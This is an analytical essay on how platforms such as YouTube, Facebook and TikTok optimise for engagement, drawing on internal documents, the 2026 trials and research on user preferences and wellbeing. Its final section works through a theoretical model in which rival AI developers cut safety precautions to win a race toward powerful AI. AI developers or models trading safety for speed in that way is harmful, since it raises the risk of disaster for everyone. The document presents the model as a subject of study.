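Cristos Goodrow, an engineer, took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, when the software was learning to maximise clicks. He told Business Insider, for *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, that someone looking for footage of a recent fight would click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would then try one video after another, and the software would count each failed attempt as a success, in the same way that Bing's bug had inflated searches.

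On 15 March 2012, YouTube began ranking videos by how long people were likely to spend watching them. Views fell by about 20% in a day. Some executives objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in ClickZ's *YouTube is "on pace to eclipse TV" thanks to savvy algorithm use*. People who made videos for a living also objected, and one called to complain that he had left his job to make videos and would now have to go back to work. Goodrow felt bad for him but thought the man's videos were misleading.

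YouTube said on its blog that the new ranking gave a video credit for the whole viewing session, including whatever the person watched afterwards, so making videos artificially long would not help. The company took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and said it meant more revenue for creators. It also noted that the average household still watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube had a lot of room to grow.

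Early figures for the effect are contradictory. YouTube wrote that total viewing time rose immediately, while Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that it had dipped, although the average time per video had grown from 2.96 to 3.95 minutes in a year. The longer-run effect is not in doubt. Later in 2012, executives set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016; optimistic forecasts put the figure at 400 million. An internal slide from March 2013 puts viewing at 175 million hours a day. Lanier calculates that the plan required growth of between 45% and 56% a year. Another slide from the same presentation lists autoplay among the ways to achieve it.

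YouTube reached the goal on time. In *You know what's cool?*, Goodrow presented the result as a measure of how much people enjoyed the videos, and calculated that one person would need more than 100,000 years to watch what users watched in a day. He had earlier told Business Insider that for every human being there were a hundred hours of YouTube they would love to watch. Anyone who believes that will see a watch-time target as a way to serve people.

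The 2012 change made YouTube better by removing the reward for deceptive thumbnails. The company accepted a steep fall in the number by which outsiders judged it, but it gave up little, because it had replaced a poor proxy with a better one, watch time, that was also closer to its advertising income. YouTube then pursued watch time hard. A senior engineer later wrote that maximising it had meant "essentially ignoring the initial intention the user had". Chapman and Steinberg report that from 2016 YouTube also measured users' satisfaction, though it kept its engagement metrics.

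### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017, people were commenting, liking and resharing less on Facebook, and for years they had been writing fewer posts of their own. Staff never worked out why, though they suspected that professional video was crowding out posts from friends. They feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. In November the team that ran the News Feed, the main stream of posts, adopted a new goal called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It then had about a month to decide how much a comment should count compared with a like.

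Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes how Facebook built its scale for scoring feedback. The company asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. The answers depended more on who gave the feedback than on what kind it was. Staff also used past experiments, in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts the author would write. The scale therefore measured partly what people found meaningful and partly what kept them posting, and keeping them posting was Facebook's business problem.

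At launch, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment earned five, and a comment of at least a few words earned 30, whether it offered condolences or insults. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's comment therefore still earned nine points.

Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018 as a sacrifice. He wrote that research suggested passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to friends, and that he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. He did not mention the decline in posting. In an internal training video, an employee said that the company had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies, and also that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The ethical and commercial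 motives may both have been real.

Time on the platform did fall, but Hagey and Horwitz report that tests that August showed the change slowing the decline in comments and mostly increasing the number of people using Facebook each day. In a 2019 research note that Metz obtained, staff also credited MSI with raising revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed. The two accounts of time spent may be compatible, since people could spend less time on Facebook overall but more of it in the feed.

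Facebook's actions in India are better evidence of its priorities than the announcement. In April 2018, staff found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of Indians who used Facebook each day on Android phones. They proposed making up the loss with more recommended video, which the company had just described as unhealthy. By the end of September, Facebook was mixing video back in for 11 countries. Early the next year, the ranking team decided that MSI no longer got people to open the app more often, and recommended a different approach.

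### What the new ranking rewarded

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook official to complain. A BuzzFeed post that made fun of white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care hardly spread. Peretti had his own reasons to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But when Facebook's researchers checked, they found that links with more negative comments got more clicks, both for BuzzFeed and for 13 other publishers and websites.

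Political parties complained too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had caused the negative share of its posts to rise from half to 80%, and Spanish parties told Facebook that they felt trapped in negative campaigning. These complaints are weaker evidence, because parties have good reason to blame somebody else for their attacks, and Facebook's researchers recorded what the parties told them rather than counting posts. The researchers had stronger evidence about reshares, where they found far more misinformation and violent content than elsewhere.

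Staff proposed a series of fixes. The fate of the main ones was mixed, according to Hagey and Horwitz and to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021).

| Date | Proposal | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Push down posts that attract unusually many angry reactions | Adopted it, though how widely is unclear |
| Late 2019 | Give "angry", "wow" and "haha" less weight than "love" and "sad" | Rejected it at the last minute |
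| Spring 2020 | For posts about politics and health, stop adding points for the comments and shares expected further along a chain of reshares | Adopted it |
| April 2020 | Extend that change to other subjects | Zuckerberg agreed to tests, but not to a launch that materially reduced MSI |
| September 2020 | Count an angry reaction as zero | Adopted it |
| August 2021 | Rely less on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts | Gradually expanded its tests |

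When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence but were just as active. Managers had rejected the change for more than a year, even though it apparently would not have reduced activity.

The angry reaction has become the best-known part of this story, and it probably gets more attention than it deserves. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised how Merrill and Oremus presented it, and the pair's own figures partly support the criticism. At first, every emoji reaction, including "love", was worth five points. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even at five points each, angry reactions would have produced only about 3% as many points as likes. The 30 points for a comment probably mattered more, because arguments produce a lot of comments.

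Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, responded that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company employed a team to catch them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades. Stone is surely right about that, but he did not answer the narrower claim by Facebook's data scientists that the ranking rewarded divisive posts. Haugen went further than the data scientists, telling the British Parliament that anger and hate were the easiest way to grow on Facebook.

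### What came out in the 2026 trials

The Los Angeles case concerned a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. In March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube's negligence was a substantial factor in harming her.

Some of the most quoted exhibits are among the least informative. In a 2012 email about a video-making app that YouTube may never have released, a YouTube employee wrote that the goal was "not viewership, it's viewer addiction". Google called such exhibits "cherry-picked, decade-old excerpts", according to Newswav. In a 2016 presentation, YouTube's main app team did say that it aspired to make the app "addictive", though people in the industry also use the word as loose praise. Tristan Harris's slides on attention, which Lanier cites as a case of Google comparing its products to slot machines, were one employee's protest against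 the practice.

The companies' own measurements are better evidence. In documents for a 2019 strategy meeting, YouTube staff noted that American teenagers watched for an average of 88 minutes a day and that 7% of teenagers were watching after midnight on school nights. Of the young users they surveyed, about 13% regretted how long they had stayed on YouTube in the past week, and 30% said it had cut into their sleep. The company therefore knew about lost sleep and had a way of tracking it, although the figures do not show how much YouTube contributed to these problems, and most of those surveyed reported no regret.

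When a group of states sued Meta in October 2023, an employee wrote in a group chat that the company's core ranking algorithm was maximising posts viewed and visits for teenagers just as it did for everyone else, "which is the thing we're being told we cannot do". Colleagues joked that nobody had asked Meta to build 30 safety tools. They thought the company could do what the states actually wanted with very little loss in its main metrics. This was a chat among colleagues, not a study, but they knew how the ranking worked.

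Arturo Béjar, who had worked on safety at Instagram, testified that he had taken data on harm to Zuckerberg and received no reply. Brian Boland, a former vice president who spent 11 years at Facebook, testified that Zuckerberg used "lockdowns" to tell the whole company what mattered most. Boland said Zuckerberg had called one over mobile phones and one over competition from Google, but never one over users' safety.

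Zuckerberg had told Congress that Instagram did not give its staff goals for increasing the time people spent on it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyers showed him documents that seemed to contradict this, including one that set a goal for 10-year-olds, who were too young to have accounts. Zuckerberg replied that he could not remember the context of an email more than ten years old, according to WYSU (2026). He said Meta had since dropped its time goals in favour of "utility and value". When the lawyers produced a 2022 document projecting that daily use would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026, he called these figures milestones that Meta would expect to reach if it did good work. The distinction is reasonable, but an outsider cannot check it, because use would also rise if the product were compulsive.

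Goodrow defended YouTube much as he had defended the 2012 change. He testified that YouTube wanted to give people value and was not designed to maximise the time they spent on it, and that it would count endless scrolling as a failure because it would mean the recommendations were poor. Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026) adds that the plaintiff's lawyer pressed him on his pay, which rose with the company's share price. Goodrow also said that his children spent five or six hours a day on the platforms and that it was very good for them, according to ABA Journal's *YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6 hours daily*. He seems to believe what he says about value, but it is harder to accept that a company with a billion-hour target was not trying to increase the time people spent on it.

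Both companies also disputed the harm. Fortune (2026) reports that YouTube's lawyer told the jury Kaley had watched for an average of only 29 minutes a day over five years. Meta's lawyer said that scientists disagree about whether social media addiction exists, and the company attributed Kaley's problems to a difficult childhood.

### The reforms of 2018 and after

The campaign for "time well spent" had its greatest influence in 2018. Google and Apple added screen-time dashboards to their phones, Facebook and Instagram added similar ones to their apps, and YouTube introduced optional reminders to take a break. Facebook had already borrowed the campaign's slogan to describe its new feed ranking. Legislators had not required any of this, so the episode is a fair test of what companies will do voluntarily, including whether they will accept lower engagement and check that their tools help.

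YouTube measured the effect of autoplay to the nearest percentage point, but it did not check closely whether its break and bedtime reminders worked. The reminders are now on by default for users under 18, and Google lists them among its safety measures in reports to European regulators. Yet in a 2025 discussion of goals for teenagers' wellbeing, YouTube staff wrote that they did not know whether the reminders worked and "haven't looked too deeply".

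TikTok later added similar tools and tested them, in part to make sure they did not reduce use too much. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) cites internal messages in which a senior manager accepted a fall of up to 5% in the time spent by groups such as minors and excessive users. For the tenth of teenagers who used the app most, at least four hours a day, that would have meant about 12 minutes less. In tests, the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. One employee warned that the company could lose revenue because these users saw advertisements. Although TikTok was prepared to accept some loss, OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that it introduced its time-limit tool to improve public trust, not to reduce use.

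Companies have accepted less engagement in other cases too. YouTube's research reportedly found that autoplay's share of viewing roughly doubled at night, and in 2021 the company turned autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17. The plaintiffs reply that YouTube made the switch to turn it back on very prominent and placed its other time-management tools deep in the settings. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group campaigning for a law on children's online safety, says YouTube also dropped features meant to protect sleep because they offered a low return. Facebook's examples are its 2020 change for political and health posts and the fall in total time that Zuckerberg predicted in 2018, although the company got more daily users in return.

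Companies made these concessions where the loss was small, where it affected only one group of users or one kind of post, or where they gained something else they wanted. The concessions are still worth having, particularly for a 14-year-old who never switches autoplay back on. But none of these cases shows a company accepting a large and lasting fall in use across its whole service to benefit its users.

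### Habit as an explanation

Money may matter less than all this suggests. The Luddite's *The Attention Economy 3* (2022), a post on an anticapitalist technology blog, argues that companies pursue engagement because it is the easiest thing to measure. Where managers expect data with every proposal, ambitious employees will work on whatever they can count, which will impress their bosses and investors whether or not it makes money. Its example is Snap, which was worth more than $13 billion although it had just lost $360 million in three months.

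Facebook's treatment of the angry reaction supports this view. The company kept a weight that turned out not to increase activity, so profit cannot be the reason, unless the company misjudged the weight's effect. The employees who thought Meta could change its ranking for teenagers with little loss were describing something similar.

Habit does not explain why YouTube in 2012 gave up views, the number everybody already counted, for a measure closer to its advertising income. It also does not explain why an employee at TikTok worried about revenue when the company tested ways to reduce use. Snap's losses are little evidence against a financial motive, since a company can lose money and still depend on selling advertisements, and its investors may be paying for profits they expect later. Companies want engagement because it makes them money, but once they have built their targets and pay around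 it, they may also keep particular settings that earn them nothing, and changing those should cost little.

### A platform without rivals

Another objection is that platforms do seek profit, but competition is not the root of the problem, since a platform with no rivals would want engagement too. YouTube in 2012 is close to a test of this. It had no competitor of similar size in online video, and Facebook became a serious one only some years later. YouTube said it preferred watch time because this would make viewers happier and increase revenue, and both reasons would have applied equally if it had been the only video site.

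YouTube's own blog post suggests that it was competing with television. If that counts as competition, every platform always has rivals, since it also competes with books and sleep. The claim that competition causes the problem would then be impossible to test, and breaking up or merging companies would make no difference to the problem.

Competition can nevertheless make things worse. In an invented example, two apps are each considering a feature that would add 6 minutes to a user's daily time in the app, 4 of them taken from the other app. The feature also annoys people, which loses the app that adopts it the equivalent of 3 minutes. An app that adopts it alone gains 3 minutes (6 − 3), while the other loses 4. If both adopt it, each ends up 1 minute down (6 − 4 − 3), but neither will drop it while the other keeps it, because dropping it alone would leave an app 4 minutes down. One company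 that owned both apps would leave the feature out. If the annoyance lost each app only 1 minute, each would gain 1 minute even when both had the feature, and the single owner would adopt it as well. Competition therefore changes the outcome only for features that mostly take time from a rival, since a single owner would also adopt features that mostly take time from sleep.

Competition can also protect users. The Facebook employee who said that people would leave an app that was bad for them was giving a business reason to treat users better. That reason is stronger when users have other apps to switch to.

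The internal documents suggest that competition influenced companies' goals more than their refusals to fix problems. Mosseri wanted to catch TikTok, and Zuckerberg called a lockdown over Google. But when Zuckerberg limited fixes to the ranking, his staff recorded the effect on MSI as the reason, and staff at TikTok worried about time spent and revenue. Executives may still have had competitors in mind without writing it down.

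## Whether engagement measures what users want

The Facebook employee who thought people would leave an app that was bad for them was relying on an old argument in economics, that people's choices reveal what they prefer. Nobody has to open Instagram, and people who do so every evening could read a book or ring a friend instead. On this view, time spent is a fair measure of value, and a company that increases it benefits its users.

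The prices people put on these services support the argument. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) asked 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X how much money they would want to give up a platform for a month. They made real offers to some randomly chosen participants, so anyone who exaggerated risked missing a payment they would have accepted. The average ranged from $78 for X to $101 for Facebook. From this, they estimate that each platform gives its American users between $53 billion and $215 billion of value a year beyond anything they pay for it. People who spent longer on a platform also tended to ask for more money, as we would expect if the argument were right.

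The payment someone would require to give something up indicates how hard it is for them to stop today, but not whether they are glad they started. A smoker, for example, would want money to go a month without cigarettes, and a heavy smoker would probably want more than a light one.

Critics argue that engagement is a poor measure of what users want, that optimising for it harms users, and that doing so harms society. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence. Someone who meant to watch one video and watched five did not get what they wanted, but they may be no worse off the next day. A feed can also give its users exactly what they want and still make the country angrier.

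### How a well-meaning platform can go wrong

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a platform run to make its users happy rather than to make a profit. They compare it to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. Some guests would be delighted if the host refilled the bowl, while others would be hoping that somebody would take it away, and the host cannot tell from the empty bowl which kind of guest this is.

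In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and sees one item after another. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
- W is what the same time would be worth if the user spent it on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
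- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The authors call this "moreishness".

A session has two parts. While the reflective self is interested, it gains v − W from each item, and this part lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self may carry on for an average of p/(1 − p) further items. Each of these costs the user W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts together gives:

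average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self knows how its sessions usually go. If the net value is below zero, it doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose that W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, so that the user wants ten items on average and gains 5 from them. The platform then tries increasingly moreish content. In one version of the example, the content is no more worthwhile than before, so v stays at 1.5. In the other, more moreish content is also more worthwhile, so v rises to 1.5 + p.

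| Moreishness (all numbers invented) | Items per session, if the user comes | Net value if quality stays the same | Net value if quality rises too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −4 (stays away) | 5 |
| 0.95 | 29 | −14 (stays away) | −4.5 (stays away) |

If moreishness rises while quality stays the same, each increase that lengthens the session makes the user worse off. Sessions are longest at a moreishness of 5/6, when the user sees 15 items and gets zero net value. Above that level, the user quits. If quality rises too, increasing moreishness benefits the user up to a point and then harms them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in both versions, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with zero net value. To the platform, the longer sessions look like steady success until the user suddenly closes the account.

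The platform observes only how long sessions last, so watching more carefully wouldn't help it avoid the mistake. A 13-item session is worth 2 to the user in one version and 9.5 in the other. It would be worth 6.5 if the platform had reached 13 items by holding the reflective self's interest for longer, with no moreishness. An A/B test would show the same 30% improvement in all three cases.

The model proves that this can happen, but not which case describes Instagram or YouTube. It also assumes that the reflective self is always right about what is good for a person, though some people are too hard on themselves about an evening of silly videos. But the model does answer Goodrow's defence of YouTube's watch-time target, since he could have sincerely wanted to serve viewers and still have given them more of what, on reflection, they didn't want. It also suggests that replacing advertisements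 with subscriptions would not be enough, since a subscription service that learned only from what people watched would make the same mistake.

### Asking people what they want

A platform could learn more about what users want by asking them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then saw both sets mixed together and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

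Users liked the ranked tweets slightly better than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, where researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. But they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18. The ranked political tweets were also much angrier (by 0.75), and ranked tweets in general left readers feeling worse about the other political side (by 0.17). Twitter's own experiments had shown that ranking by engagement kept people on the service for longer, but that extra time seems to have come with very little extra approval.

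However, users in the audit did not reject the ranked feed as a whole, so the results are less unfavourable to Twitter than critics sometimes suggest. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they considered each tweet separately, unlike people scrolling through a feed.

Milli and colleagues then reordered about twenty tweets for each person according to what that person said they wanted to see. The reordered tweets were less angry and less partisan, but largely because the new ranking dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. What people ask for is also a proxy for what they want and has its own faults, as developers who train chatbots on users' ratings have found.

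Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, are more hopeful about letting people choose. They gave young American adults one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. The participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts based on how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but had not reacted to those sources more often than to low-quality ones.

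Twenty of them later built news feeds from 15 posts. Their feeds favoured trustworthy sources and resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Their feeds also included about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking, so Milli's worry about one-sided feeds did not come true here.

The study examines how people reason about feeds, but it is weak evidence of how common the gap is, because the researchers left out the four people who showed no gap in order to interview those who did. Participants also built the feed for an imaginary person, such as an 18-year-old with no settled politics. The researchers hoped this would stop participants trying to look virtuous, but people may well choose more wholesome reading for an 18-year-old than they would enjoy themselves.

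### Paying for a lock

A weakness of surveys is that people can say they would like to spend less time on Facebook without having to do anything about it. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment that let people act on such wishes. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

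One randomly chosen group could use the app to set themselves daily limits that took effect the next day. Although nobody paid them to do so, 89% set limits, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they already used their phones exactly as much as they wanted.

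For three weeks, the researchers also paid randomly chosen participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used social media for 12 minutes a day less than the other participants. Some use therefore comes from habits formed by earlier use, an effect that Kleinberg's model leaves out.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimate that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no trouble with self-control. On that estimate, people would choose more than two-thirds of their current use in advance. The effect varied widely. Poor self-control added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The defence that people choose how much they use social media is roughly right about the first group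 and badly wrong about the second, and a company that looks only at total hours cannot tell the two groups apart.

The exact share is uncertain. People chose to join the study, the pandemic had just begun, and short videos have since spread to every large platform. The researchers also guided participants through setting their limits, which phone makers generally do not do. Apple's and Google's tools let people override a limit the moment they reach it, when the temptation is strongest.

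### Products that users would pay to remove

Even people with perfect self-control could end up using something they wish did not exist, if everyone they know is using it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) call this a collective trap, or a product market trap, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They looked for it in 2023 by asking more than 1,000 American college students about the same app in different circumstances.

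The researchers first asked the usual question of how much a student would want to be paid to give up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. On average, users wanted $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. The researchers then asked about a plan under which every participating student at the university, including the person answering, would deactivate the app. Users were willing to pay an average of $24 for this to happen with TikTok and $6 with Instagram. As with Aral's offers, the answers could have real consequences, because the researchers promised to carry out the plan if they could recruit two-thirds of the students.

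The average user stays on TikTok because quitting alone would be worse. If being on a campus without TikTok is valued at $0, the average user is at −$24 when everybody uses it. Quitting alone would cost that user another $55, for a total of −$79. This is a prisoner's dilemma among users, and it would exist even if one company owned every social media platform.

It also changes the meaning of the large sums that Aral and colleagues found. They asked people to price a month without a platform while others kept using it, so part of the price may be compensation for being left out, a harm the platform itself creates. A company can even gain by making that harm worse. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple, whose phones show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, so everyone in a conversation can see who lacks an iPhone.

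They ran the same test on map apps to check whether students just liked the idea of switching off technology, and found that students wanted to keep the maps. A later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that among users who wished an app did not exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying on it, cited by 40% of such users for TikTok and 76% for Instagram.

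There are reasons for caution about the numbers. Only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused may have liked the apps most. The Instagram result is also much closer to zero than the TikTok result. And when the researchers asked TikTok users whether they would prefer a world without it, only 33% said yes, although 60% had been willing to pay for a shared month off. Perhaps students would like a month's holiday from TikTok but would not want it abolished. The trap looks real for at least a large minority of these students, but nobody has yet shown how far it extends beyond American campuses.

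Some parents have found a way out of a similar trap by committing together. In the American campaign Wait Until 8th, which Allcott and colleagues describe, families promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about 14. The promise takes effect only once at least ten families have signed from the same grade at the same school, so no child is the only one without a phone. More than 145,000 families have joined.

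### Whether it makes people worse off

People can use something too much without suffering from it. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut back, an overall measure of wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, between a quarter and two-fifths of the effect of treatments such as group training or self-help therapy. The gain came mainly from better concentration. Happiness, satisfaction with life, depression and anxiety did not clearly change. In two other experiments they cite, people who left Facebook or Instagram for four or five weeks improved by 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations. A French experiment, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, points in the same direction, though it also suggests that people who leave know less about politics.

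Allcott and colleagues estimate that poor self-control costs American users about $20 billion a year in total, while estimates of a single platform's value to them range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. On those figures, adults are overusing something that does them more good than harm. But the calculation ignores the collective trap, which could reverse that conclusion.

None of these experiments included anyone under 18, though the fiercest argument is about teenagers. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety that began in several countries in the early 2010s. The idea is worth taking seriously because teenagers have less self-control than adults and care more about being left out. Lost sleep, which young users reported in YouTube's own survey, is one plausible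 cause of harm.

Sceptics reply that most of the evidence is correlational, and that unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones because they are unhappy. The correlation is also small. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski calculated in 2019 that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing among adolescents in three large surveys. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, though the committee accepted that some young people come to harm.

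An average can hide severe harm to a few, as the wide spread in Allcott's results suggests. A collective trap would be a more basic problem, because comparing a girl who uses Instagram with a classmate who does not would miss any harm it does to both, for example by replacing parties they would otherwise have gone to. Even an experiment that paid one teenager to quit would mostly measure the effect of being left out.

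School phone rules come closer to the right test because they apply to all pupils at once. By May 2026, at least 37 American states had restricted phones in schools. Allcott and colleagues cite four studies from 2025 and 2026 as evidence that such rules can improve pupils' wellbeing, their academic results or both. But a 2025 study of 30 English secondary schools by Victoria Goodyear and colleagues found no difference in mental wellbeing between pupils at schools with strict and permissive phone rules. These studies are about phones during lessons and breaks, so they reveal little about how recommender systems affect teenagers at night.

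Social media probably harms some teenagers, particularly heavy users who lose sleep because of it. It is much less certain that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression. A jury can properly decide that a product harmed one young woman, as the Los Angeles jury did, without deciding what caused that rise.

### Whether feeds divide a country

The best-known attempt to measure harm to society took place around the 2020 American election, when Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram alongside its own researchers. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen volunteers a feed in time order instead of the usual ranking for three months. These volunteers spent substantially less time on the platforms. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research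 Studies* that they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which suggests that a company that gave up its ranking would lose users' time to rivals that kept theirs.

On Facebook, people with the changed feed saw about half as much uncivil content but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. They were not measurably less hostile to the other party, more moderate on the issues or better informed than people with the ordinary feed.

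Other experiments in the project had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers showed 23,377 users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including belief in false claims. Removing reshared posts made no detectable difference to polarisation, and *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports the same result for removing political advertisements for six weeks.

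These are large and careful studies, and they count against the idea that a person's feed quickly reshapes their politics. Critics dispute how much more the results show. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to slow false stories about voter fraud, so the original researchers compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the ranking. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the period when those changes could have had an effect.

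This seriously weakens the finding that Facebook's ranking protects people from untrustworthy sources, since the ordinary ranking may protect them less. It matters less for the finding about attitudes, although a harsher ranking might have produced a difference that the cautious one did not. Michael Wagner, the independent academic the project appointed to observe it, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

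Each experiment also changed the feeds of some individuals and not others, so, like an A/B test, it could not detect an effect that reached both groups, such as publishers and politicians learning to write more provocative posts.

An experiment that Meta had no part in produced a different result. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote software that reordered feeds on X without the company's help. During the 2024 presidential campaign, they used it for ten days to change the prominence of posts expressing partisan hatred or antidemocratic attitudes in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. This shifted the volunteers' feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

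The two results may not conflict. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds other political material, and these effects could cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the ranking of hostile posts. The two-point shift they found is small, and nobody knows whether it would last. But it came from only ten days of reordering, and the hostile posts were of the kind that engagement ranking favoured in Milli's audit.

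The case that social media leads people to believe falsehoods is weaker still. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* summarises earlier work that found political misinformation to be a tiny part of what circulates on social media. It also summarises a survey that followed American adults in 2016 and found no clear link between using Facebook and believing falsehoods. Critics who argue that social media harms society as a whole still rely heavily on the self-interested complaints that publishers and political parties made to Facebook.

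## Competitive pressure among AI developers

The complaint about AI developers is that fear of a rival makes them careless, and it depends less on what users want. Theorists worked out how this could happen years before there was much of an industry to observe.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has four rules:

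- Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so every precaution costs speed.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety makes no difference.

A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. Every team scores 0 if there is a disaster. When e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

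Suppose there are two teams, µ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. Both start at a safety of 0.9, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.9 to it, the chance that its AI will work, so it gains about 0.009. It also loses 0.005, because the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Since the gain is larger than the loss, both teams keep cutting safety until it falls to 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005.

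The chance of disaster is now 50%. Each team's expected score is 0.25, but it would have been 0.5 if both had stayed at total safety. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each team chooses how much safety to give up. With n teams, safety settles at µ/(e × n), capped at 1.

In the model, the chance of disaster depends on what the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Suppose chance has given the two teams capabilities of 0.7 and 0.4. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability, so the stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.35. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team lowers its safety level to 0.3, because at any higher level its rival could overtake it and still have some chance of a working AI. In this example, the chance of disaster is 50% when the teams know neither capability, 65% when each knows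 only its own, and 70% when both know both.

Those figures are for one pair of capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also give the average over all capabilities that could arise by chance. Here µ is still 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
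| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
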